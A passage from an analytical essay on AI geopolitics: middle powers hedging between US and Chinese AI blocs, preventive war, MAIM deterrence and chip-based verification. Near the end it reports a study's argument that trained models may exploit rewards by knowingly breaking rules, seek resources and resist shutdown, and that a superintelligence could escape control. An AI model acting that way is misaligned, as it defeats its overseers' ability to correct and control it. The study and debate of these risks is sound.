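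A demand to give up Chinese models altogether would be more serious. The Chinese model insures the country against losing American access, so its value as insurance depends on how likely that access is to continue. If the chance is 90 percent, a country that gives up the Chinese model loses 0.7 on average (a 10 percent chance of losing 7). If the chance is only 70 percent, it loses 2.1. Below 70 percent, a country that had to choose one supplier permanently would do better with the Chinese one, because the American model would be worth less than 7 on average. Washington can therefore demand exclusivity only if other governments trust it not to cut them off.

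### How five partners have responded

Kazakhstan is the clearest case of a country trying to belong to both blocs. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later he went to Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of WAICO. As of August, it was the only country known to have joined both. In 2026 its government agreed to a cluster of data centres involving NVIDIA that could bring in as much as $10 billion, according to ABC News. Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in Kazakhstan in 2025, according to local officials. The country has minerals that both sides want, cheap electricity, and long borders with both China and Russia.

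Kazakhstan is hedging by joining both groups, though neither membership has so far required it to give up much. "Everyone is hedging," the former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova told the Associated Press. If Washington makes Kazakhstan choose, its choice will reveal more about its alignment than its two signatures do. If the NVIDIA deal goes ahead in full, Kazakhstan would lose far more investment by siding with China than by siding with the United States, but it shares a border with China.

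**Indonesia** joined WAICO but not Pax Silica. In January 2025 it became a full member of BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. Chinese companies control about three-quarters of Indonesia's capacity to refine nickel, its most important mineral for high technology. Yet Indonesia promised in a trade deal announced in July 2025 to lift restrictions on exporting critical minerals to the United States. Microsoft has committed $1.7 billion to data centres and training there, and Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian family of language models, started from open models by Google and Meta. Bean notes that Washington has included Indonesia in plans for the second phase of its cargo project, despite the country's absence from Pax Silica.

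Indonesia's memberships suggest that it has sided with China, but its contracts look like hedging. Since November, American exporters have needed licences to ship advanced chips to five countries, including Indonesia. Indonesia's decision to join WAICO does not seem to explain its inclusion, because Singapore is also on the list, despite being a founder of Pax Silica and having signed the San Francisco Declaration one day before the Commerce Department issued the rule.

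**The UAE** comes closest to bandwagoning. Its main AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. In November 2025 Washington allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips. G42 has since proposed an assurance framework designed to meet Pax Silica's requirements, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). In 2026 the United States relaxed chip restrictions on the UAE after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

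G42 gave up Chinese suppliers that it could have kept, and the UAE got chips in return, which is what Schweller called bandwagoning for profit. The UAE has bandwagoned in hardware, where the American lead is large, but hedged in models, where the lead is small. In 2025 an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, an open reasoning model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners".

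The other Gulf states have not all made the same formal commitments. Qatar signed both American documents and was among the ten in San Francisco, while Bahrain signed the looser statement. Saudi Arabia made a separate AI agreement with Washington in November 2025.

**India** fears China, which gives it a reason to join the American group that Kazakhstan and the UAE lack. Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another on the disputed border in 2020, and India then banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps. Joining Pax Silica is balancing against China in Walt's sense, but it is harder to classify as a move towards the United States, because relations between India and the United States have been poor. In August 2025 Washington raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent, partly to punish India for buying Russian oil. The two governments agreed to lower them only weeks before India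 signed. At the ceremony Helberg said, "we say no to weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). He meant dependence on China, but the phrase could also describe India's exposure to American tariffs.

In 2024 the Indian government approved about $1.25 billion over five years for a national AI programme, which rents chips to Indian developers at subsidised prices and supports models in Indian languages. American companies plan to spend much more in India. Late in 2025 Google promised $15 billion for a data-centre hub, Microsoft $17.5 billion for cloud and AI, and Amazon $35 billion for all its Indian businesses by 2030. Most of the chips in the government's programme are also American. India is hedging against the United States, but it could not do so for long if Washington stopped selling it chips.

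**The European Union** signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Thirteen days earlier, the American government had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and EU officials had responded by stressing digital sovereignty. Helberg called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive".

The EU has been funding efforts to make itself more independent in AI since early 2025, when the Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for large data centres called gigafactories. That September the Dutch company ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, the leading French AI developer. But the EU also told Washington in August 2025 that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its data centres and planned to adopt security rules in line with American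 ones. The United States would find it harder to cut off a European data centre full of NVIDIA chips than an account with an American company, because chips that have already arrived keep working, though the data centre would still need American replacements after a few years.

This is hedging, and it is more expensive than Kazakhstan's. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, gives Europe some influence because American companies have to follow it to sell there. But it is not soft balancing, since it sets the same rules for Mistral as for OpenAI.

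None of the five states is balancing against the United States by Kaufman and colleagues' standard, and none has fully aligned with China. This fits Wohlforth's view that a large lead discourages resistance. Walt could point out that the June shutdown made governments want independence more, even though the American lead did not change that week. After the shutdown, Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, said he expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models, at least marginally.

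### What middle powers can do

Chan calls countries such as Kazakhstan and Indonesia "swing countries" because both powers want something from them. Their bargaining position depends on the two powers competing and would weaken if either won or if the blocs forced them to choose. The Associated Press cited experts who thought this position would not last much longer.

Complete independence isn't a realistic alternative. A self-sufficient country would need its own minerals, chipmaking machines, factories, memory chips, power stations and models. Bean writes that no nation can do all this alone, not even the United States, which relies on TSMC and ASML. Money is also an obstacle. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested about $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres and the equipment inside them. The EU will spend €20 billion on its gigafactories over several years, around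 6 percent of what the four companies invested in that one year.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment has argued that most middle powers should stop trying to build frontier models. He thinks they should instead secure access to other countries' models, adopt them well, and gain bargaining power by becoming indispensable somewhere in the supply chain. This agrees with Ding's view that countries gain most from spreading a technology widely. The strategy's weakness is that adoption increases dependence. A hospital system that uses an American model for every diagnosis has more to lose from a shutdown than one that hardly uses AI.

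But a country can protect itself against a shutdown without being self-sufficient. It needs enough computers under its own control to run its hospitals, power grid and tax office on an open-weight model for a year or two, and staff who have practised the switch. The model might be several months behind the best, which is tolerable for most of this work but less so for cyber defence, where an attacker might have the newer model. The plan also relies on somebody continuing to publish good open-weight models, and for now most of those come from China.

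Middle powers have more leverage when they act together. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, home to ASML, Tokyo Electron and the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, could slow the construction of American data centres considerably. But they would hurt their own best customers and quarrel with the country that protects them, so the threat is hard to believe except in an emergency. A modest request would be more credible, such as asking for a written promise that Washington will consult them before it cuts off their citizens' access to American AI. NATO's members got a similar promise about the use of nuclear weapons in 1962.

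So far, the countries with chokepoints haven't bargained as a group. Bean describes Pax Silica as a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which Washington makes a separate agreement with each partner based on what that partner can offer. This is flexible, but each government negotiates alone with a much stronger one. WAICO has a Council where members could bargain together, but China is the only member with a chokepoint.

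### Companies that own the models

American companies own the strongest AI models and decide who may use them and for what. Hegemonic stability theory and balance-of-power theory are both about states, so it is hard to use them to describe what "the United States" is offering or threatening.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how far a company can resist its own government. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic went to court, while OpenAI made its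 own agreement with the Pentagon.

The US government could not simply order Anthropic to change its terms, the way it could order an army unit to change its plans. It could punish the company and buy from a rival, which worked because the rival's model was about as good. If one company were far ahead, the government would have to accept its terms or seize it.

Four months later the same company obeyed the government within hours. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the ban covered even citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had no good way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that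 night. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of American export controls of this kind. Anthropic complied although it thought the security problem was narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Its older models stayed available, and by December it was again selling a Fable model to the public.

Washington is much better at stopping a company than at making it do something. This poses little difficulty for balance-of-power theory, because a government that can shut off a model overnight has considerable coercive power, whoever owns the model, and other governments are right to treat that power as American. But even if Washington shows restraint, the company's board could still decide to cut off access. If, for example, the chance of losing access in a given year is 10 percent because of the government and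 5 percent because of the company, and the two risks are independent, the total chance is about 14.5 percent.

Hegemonic stability theory has more trouble accounting for private firms, because a hegemon has to supply things as well as withhold them. The State Department can promise partners access to the "full stack", but it doesn't own the stack, and companies will build in Kazakhstan or India only if they expect a profit. The June order also hurt the department's campaign, because the Commerce Department cut partners off from the best American AI in the same month that Helberg was recruiting them. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that Helberg had to defend the government's caution about releasing the most advanced models. Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, said that the order had left the industry "kind of frozen in place".

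In China, too, private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot make the best models, and they publish them partly for commercial reasons. Beijing has more ways to direct these companies, but it faces a similar difficulty. If it restricts exports of their models for security reasons, it takes away the most attractive thing China can offer the members of WAICO.

### How durable are the two blocs?

Each bloc meets some of the six conditions that might hold a technology order together, though much of the evidence is only a few months old.

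| Condition | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's gain | Probably yes: cooperation on supply chains for little public money | Probably yes: support at the UN and customers for Chinese technology |
| Members' gain | Uneven: large deals for some, few joint results | Mostly promises so far |
| Common threat | China, for Japan, India and Australia; much less so for Kazakhstan or Qatar | None that all members share |
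| Restraint | Doubtful since the June shutdown | China can lose a vote, but it has used its hold on rare earths |
| Costly exit | Leaving is free; losing American chips is not | Low: a year's notice |
| New terms | Easy to change, but members have no vote | Formal rules, still untested |

Pax Silica's biggest weakness is that the United States shows too little restraint toward its members. Japan, Britain and Australia were founding members, but their citizens lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else's. Singapore's membership did not exempt it from the new chip licences either. A government could reasonably ask what a "trusted partner" gets that an ordinary customer doesn't. The group is easy to adapt, though, and Helberg told IANS that he wanted it to be "a two-way street" (*AI security*, 2026). An agreement to exempt members that meet security standards from the next emergency order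 would be an early sign that he meant it.

WAICO demands so little of its members that they have hardly any reason to leave, but this also makes membership weak evidence of loyalty. Vietnam, for example, signed while disputing islands in the South China Sea with Beijing. Membership in CoCom, by contrast, meant giving up sales. Many of WAICO's members dislike the idea of an American monopoly in AI, but they haven't had to give up anything to prevent one, and some buy American chips.

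Kazakhstan could be the first real test of both blocs. Expelling it from Pax Silica would make the American warning more believable to the other members, but Washington would lose a mineral supplier it wanted in order to depend less on China. If Kazakhstan stays in both groups without penalty, other governments will probably conclude that they can do the same.

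## Shifts in power and the risk of preventive attack

Kazakhstan can belong to both blocs only while the United States and China are at peace. Balance-of-power theorists mostly expect peace between evenly matched rivals, because neither can count on winning a war. But the political scientist A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory, set out in *World Politics* (1958), holds that peace is safest when one state is far ahead. The leader has little reason to attack because the existing order suits it, and a weak challenger would lose a war. War becomes likely when a challenger that dislikes the order has nearly caught up and can hope to change it by force.

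### When a challenger catches up

Some challengers overtake the leading state peacefully, which is why Organski added the condition that the challenger must dislike the existing order. The United States passed Britain in manufacturing before 1900 without a war, but Britain and Germany were fighting by 1914. Organski thought Americans were broadly content with the order Britain had built and Germans were not. This is plausible, though dissatisfaction is much easier to identify once a war has started. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980) and found that the leading contenders fought major wars only when one was overtaking another, and even then only about half the time.

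Organski expected the challenger to start the war. Gilpin thought a declining leader also has a strong motive to launch a preventive attack, which would weaken the challenger while the leader still has the advantage. Germany in 1914 had both motives. It was challenging Britain, and some of its leaders also wanted to fight Russia soon, because they expected the Russian army to be too strong to defeat by about 1917.

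Whether China has caught up with the United States depends on the measure. Scholars in this tradition usually speak of parity once the challenger has 80 percent of the leader's power. In 2024 the Chinese economy was about two-thirds the size of the American one at market exchange rates, so by that measure the dangerous period has not begun. After adjusting for lower Chinese prices, China's economy was already about 30 percent larger.

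*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that the theory suits AI well because it treats power as the product of population, economic capacity and political capacity, and AI could change all three. Most writers on the US-China rivalry treat AI more narrowly, as a separate capability or an industry. The paper's argument is conceptual, so it doesn't establish which country would gain. China has about four times as many people as the United States, an advantage that would shrink if AI did most work. But China might spread AI through its factories faster than the United States. If AI mainly helps the United States, the leader would pull further ahead and the challenger would have to fear decline, which is the reverse of the situation Organski had in mind.

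### Why two states may fight over a future neither wants

War destroys things both sides value, so there is usually some way to divide what is in dispute that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to agree on one. Part of his answer was the commitment problem. A rising state may promise not to use its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong.

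Suppose two states dispute a port that earns 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period decides who keeps the port for both periods and costs each side 0.2. If they stay at peace, the rising state offers the declining one a share of the earnings in each period. In the second period, it offers only what the declining state could win by fighting then.

If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2, attacking now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4. If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the first period. In the second period, war would be worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 = 0, so the rising state offers nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 1, which is less than 1.4, so the declining state attacks. If the shift is small enough, it prefers to wait.

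| | Chance falls from 0.8 to 0.2 | Chance falls from 0.7 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Peace, first period (at most) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Peace, second period | 0 | 0.4 |
| Peace, total (at most) | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Both states would do better with a deal than with the war in the first column. The rising state expects only 0.2 from the war (0.2 × 2 − 0.2). If it gave up all of the port's earnings in the first period and half in the second, it would have 0.5 and the declining state 1.5. But when the second period comes, it has no reason to give half the earnings to a state that would gain nothing by fighting. The declining state can foresee this, so it attacks. Neither government has misjudged the other, and neither needs to be aggressive by nature. Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed in 2006 that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even when both sides have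 complete information.

Large enough losses from fighting would prevent the war. If each side lost more than 0.6 by fighting, instead of 0.2, waiting would be better even with the large shift. A nuclear war would do far more damage than any port is worth, which is the main reason to doubt that the United States and China would fight over AI.

### Could Washington promise restraint?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the commitment problem to the possibility that the United States gets extremely powerful AI well before anyone else. Other governments might fear that the United States would then threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". The United States could promise not to, but Patell and Guest see two obstacles to making that promise credible.

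One obstacle is the size of the shift. Governments usually keep public promises partly because breaking them damages their reputation. A state that could get its way in everything would have little need for a good reputation, so an aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it was strong enough and then break it. The other obstacle is that governments change. Even if Beijing believed the current president, it would have to guess what a later one would want, or what the same one would want with so much more power. American policy on selling chips to China has reversed more than once since 2022, which makes that harder to predict.

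Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain. To justify an attack, it would have to believe that AI can give one state overwhelming power, that the United States is on course to get that power, and that Washington would use it to trample its rivals. Suppose the large shift in the example is only a possibility, and that without it the declining state's chance of winning stays at 0.8 and it gets 0.6 in the second period. It should then attack only if it thinks the shift is more than one-third likely. A government that put each of the three beliefs at 70 percent would be just above that level, with a combined probability of 34 percent. If reassurance reduced any one of them to 60 percent, the combined probability would fall to 29 percent and waiting would be better. Washington might therefore prevent an attack without being fully trusted.

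### How likely is an attack over AI?

The most direct assessment is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025). They worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low, but they thought a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one.

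Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes the four variables from the revised version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. The table applies them to the United States and China.

| Variable | An attack is more likely if | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | It looks large, fast and lasting | Chinese models are months behind, but China has far less computing power |
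| Effectiveness of force | A few strikes would cause a long delay | The United States has many data centres, but most advanced chips come from Taiwan |
| Cost of force | The attacker can avoid serious retaliation | Both have nuclear weapons, though covert sabotage is cheaper |
| Whether conflict looks inevitable | The rival seems certain to attack or make extreme demands once stronger | The two are rivals over Taiwan and technology, but have extended their trade truce |

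It makes sense that preserving a monopoly would be the stronger motive. A state that already had AGI would know what it could do, and might expect it to reduce its losses in an attack. A state without it would have to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast. Nuclear history gives this some support. Israel bombed unfinished reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. However, leaders of nuclear powers often held back even when a rival could not yet do so. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the four years when it was the only nuclear power, though some Americans urged it to. It also considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it.

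Taiwan is the most worrying exception to the general argument about what an attacker would lose. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. A blockade could cut off the supply of chips without a strike on American soil. China also has less to lose because export controls already stop TSMC from making the best Chinese designs. But the United States might fight for Taiwan, and both economies would suffer badly.

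The risk of preventive attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government after the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Clark sees a dilemma in telling leaders how powerful AI could become. It might make them more willing to use force, but leaders who don't take powerful AI seriously will do little to make it safe.

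### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. They argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres if necessary. If every government expected this, none would dare to seek dominance. They called the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They thought MAIM already described relations between the leading AI powers, and that governments should try to make it more stable.

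States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied operations against Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. In each case, though, the two sides were already at war or the target was much weaker. The paper adds that mutual sabotage could be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and disrupt it.

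Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier steps hold:

- **China expects to lose nearly all its power** if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
- **China's sabotage delays American AI** by at least six months (60 percent).
- **The United States backs down** rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

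Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as described. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome the strategy is supposed to prevent. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, and Delaney notes that the steps affect one another, since China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

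In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr rejects the strategy of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). He argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious moment to attack, because AI improves through many small steps and intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable. He expects that both governments would watch each other's laboratories with near paranoia. In his view, MAIM reverses Cold War deterrence by making striking first the policy. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after being attacked, which made striking first pointless.

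Delaney replies to objections like these that NATO has no exact rule about when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russian pilots are still more careful than they would be if NATO never did. Delaney adds that sabotage could begin with small cyberattacks, which would show how seriously China took the matter and leave time to negotiate. These are fair points about limited sabotage, but they help less with Mazarr's objection about first strikes, because a country that thought its rival was close to success would have little time for gradual warnings. If data centres became hard to disrupt covertly, only the most dangerous threats would be left.

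*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similarly gloomy result with a series of game-theory models. In the simplest one, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated. But each is better off choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the competition worse.

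### Resilience, and whether speed helps

RAND's alternative is to make attacks less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to protect its AI industry against disruption and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down, and they draw on the measures that made the superpowers' nuclear rivalry more stable. Burdette and Demelash similarly recommended data centres that are spread out, hardened and able to take over from one another.

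Either part of the Rideout strategy would change the result in the port example. If the rising state's defences reduced the declining state's chance of winning now from 0.8 to below 0.6, an attack would be worth less than 1.0 and the declining state would wait. If instead the declining state knew it could counter new weapons well enough to keep its later chance of winning above 0.6, peace would be worth more than 1.4 and it would also wait. The second change requires China to have good defences too, which American planners may find harder to accept.

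The Rideout strategy and MAIM lead to opposite advice on building data centres. According to Delaney, anyone who wants MAIM to work should put data centres in remote places and stop short of the best cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and disrupt it without killing many people. Rideout calls for the strongest protection available. Strong protection seems the better choice, since weak security would also help criminals and thieves. But it takes years to build, and a rival that expects to lose its chance of a successful attack may be most tempted to attack just before the work is finished.

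Mazarr's own strategy combines this kind of resilience with better intelligence, continued investment and formal promises between countries not to attack each other's AI projects. It rests partly on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country faces a sudden defeat. AI has kept improving in steps, as he expected, but the sharp rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research suggests that the steps have been quick.

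The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that fast progress could make war less likely in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which governments can only guess at one another's abilities. She argues that a faster, more open race would shorten that period and give everyone similar expectations. Once AGI existed, it might also help governments predict events and avoid misunderstandings. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that competition is already making companies neglect safety, and that a faster race would make that neglect more dangerous.

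Kreps is right that uncertainty can cause wars, but clearer information averts a preventive attack only if it is reassuring. In the example, a government that puts the chance of a large shift at 20 percent will wait, but it will attack if fast progress then proves that the shift is coming. Her argument is also in tension with Burdette and Demelash's finding that leaders who expect rapid change are more likely to use force.

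Fearon's essay in the collection gives a reason to expect reassuring news, arguing that even a country with AGI could not safely attack a nuclear power. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon at once, without ever being able to rehearse the operation fully. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off computer networks. If Fearon is right, no amount of AI would leave China as helpless as the declining state in the example. Karl Mueller, who also worked on Rideout, points out in his essay that this would calm a crisis only if leaders believed it.

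### A race that both sides could lose

The discussion so far assumes that a state will control the powerful AI it builds. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think this leaves out the worst danger, which is that humanity could lose control of AI systems much more capable than itself. They also accept the two familiar risks of an arms race, falling behind and starting a war.

Rendall and colleagues begin with how AI models are trained. Developers reward a model for doing what they want, but many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so the model may act very differently in a new situation. Capable models also find unintended ways to earn rewards, sometimes by knowingly breaking rules. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. Rendall and colleagues note that this resembles the argument, made by Waltz and similar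 theorists, that states need to survive before they can pursue anything else. It is disputed how likely an AI is to seek resources and resist being switched off, and they do not claim that disaster is certain.

A race increases the danger because it leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes cooperation harder. If several countries are racing, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race anyway, because a comfortable lead would allow it to slow down for safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed both that China would not attack first and that an American government would use its lead for safety. The lead may also be too small. If Chinese developers are three months behind, an American laboratory can pause for at most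 three months before they catch up.

Neither hegemonic stability theory nor balance-of-power theory accounts for this danger. In Kindleberger's theory the leading state can refuse to supply order, and in Gilpin's it can abuse its position, but in neither can it lose that position to its own technology. Waltz thought that states that copy a successful rival are more likely to survive. But if the technology is AI that nobody can reliably control, copying it protects each state from the others while adding to the danger they all share. Power transition theory also leaves this danger out, because it is about which state will lead.

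Researchers disagree about whether a shared danger would make governments cooperate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it would not, because a catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so the danger does not affect either side's decision about whether to race. Root finds that adding shared risks to his models can make cooperation possible. Both can be right, as a simple case shows.

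Suppose two rivals have equal chances of winning a race in which the winner gains 1 and the loser gets nothing. If either side races, there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 10, an average loss of 1. If the rival is going to race anyway, joining in is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is better than the −1 from staying out. The risk of catastrophe doesn't affect this choice because it is the same either way. But if both sides agree to hold back and share the gains, each gets 0.5, while breaking the agreement to race alone is worth 1 − 1 = 0. In this example, the risk deters a side from racing only if it believes the other is keeping the agreement.

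The case for racing in this example also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 20 percent, joining would be worth −1.5 and staying out would be better. Rendall and colleagues' argument about neglected safety makes it more plausible that a second racer would raise the risk. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

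Loss of control also changes the argument about preventive attack because, as Delaney notes, an American superintelligence that escaped control would be as bad for China as one that Washington used against it. American promises of restraint would not ease that fear, because China would also have to trust American engineering. But the United States would gain from making Chinese AI safer, too. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The same reasoning supports sharing AI safety methods, which requires no treaty.

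*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that even if better safety methods made AI obey its owners perfectly, the AI could still be misused or lead to a preventive war.

### Can chips make promises credible?

Ferguson wants a new détente between the superpowers based on AI arms control, though he sees little sign of one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Kreps's essay, argue that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AI because inspectors would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets to tell military AI from civilian AI. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry recognisable marks or run on distinct hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and stay in valuable markets.

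Other researchers want to build verification into AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a chip with a second, trusted processor that could prove what the chip had done and limit what it could do in future. Two countries might agree, for example, not to train models above a certain size without each other's consent, and the trusted processors would report or block large training runs. Such an agreement addresses the commitment problem because it limits what the rising state can do later without depending on its goodwill.

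Such a guarantee would not have to be perfect. In the port example, the rising state could have prevented the war by promising half of the second period's earnings, if the declining state was more than 80 percent sure of receiving them. That is still a high standard for a device that one of the two rivals may have designed.

Each side would worry about hidden weaknesses in the device. People have long suspected that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and Aarne and Petrie think flaws in a chip's physical defences could be even harder to spot. They suggest either designing the device jointly or using two processors, one from each bloc, and shutting the chip down if their outputs disagree. But the part that compares the outputs would need a protective casing that both sides trusted, and physical protection against tampering is a less developed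 science than encryption.

Inspectors would also have to check that factories followed the design. If they test a fraction *p* of all chips at random, the chance of catching at least one of *n* compromised chips is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Testing one chip in a thousand would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised chips about 63 percent of the time, but a batch of 100 only about 10 percent of the time. That rate of testing might discourage a government from secretly training a large model, which takes many chips. It would do little to prevent the theft of a powerful model because, as Aarne and Petrie note, a single compromised chip might be enough to get the model out of the system.

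The hardest problem is chips without the device. A government could make them in secret or collect old, unregistered ones. Aarne and Petrie propose to track chips from the factory onwards, keep a register of factories and large data centres, and rely on intelligence agencies to look for hidden ones. They think a basic system could grow fairly quickly, but that strong assurance would take longer. Many chips, including those smuggled into China, would also be missing from the register at the start.
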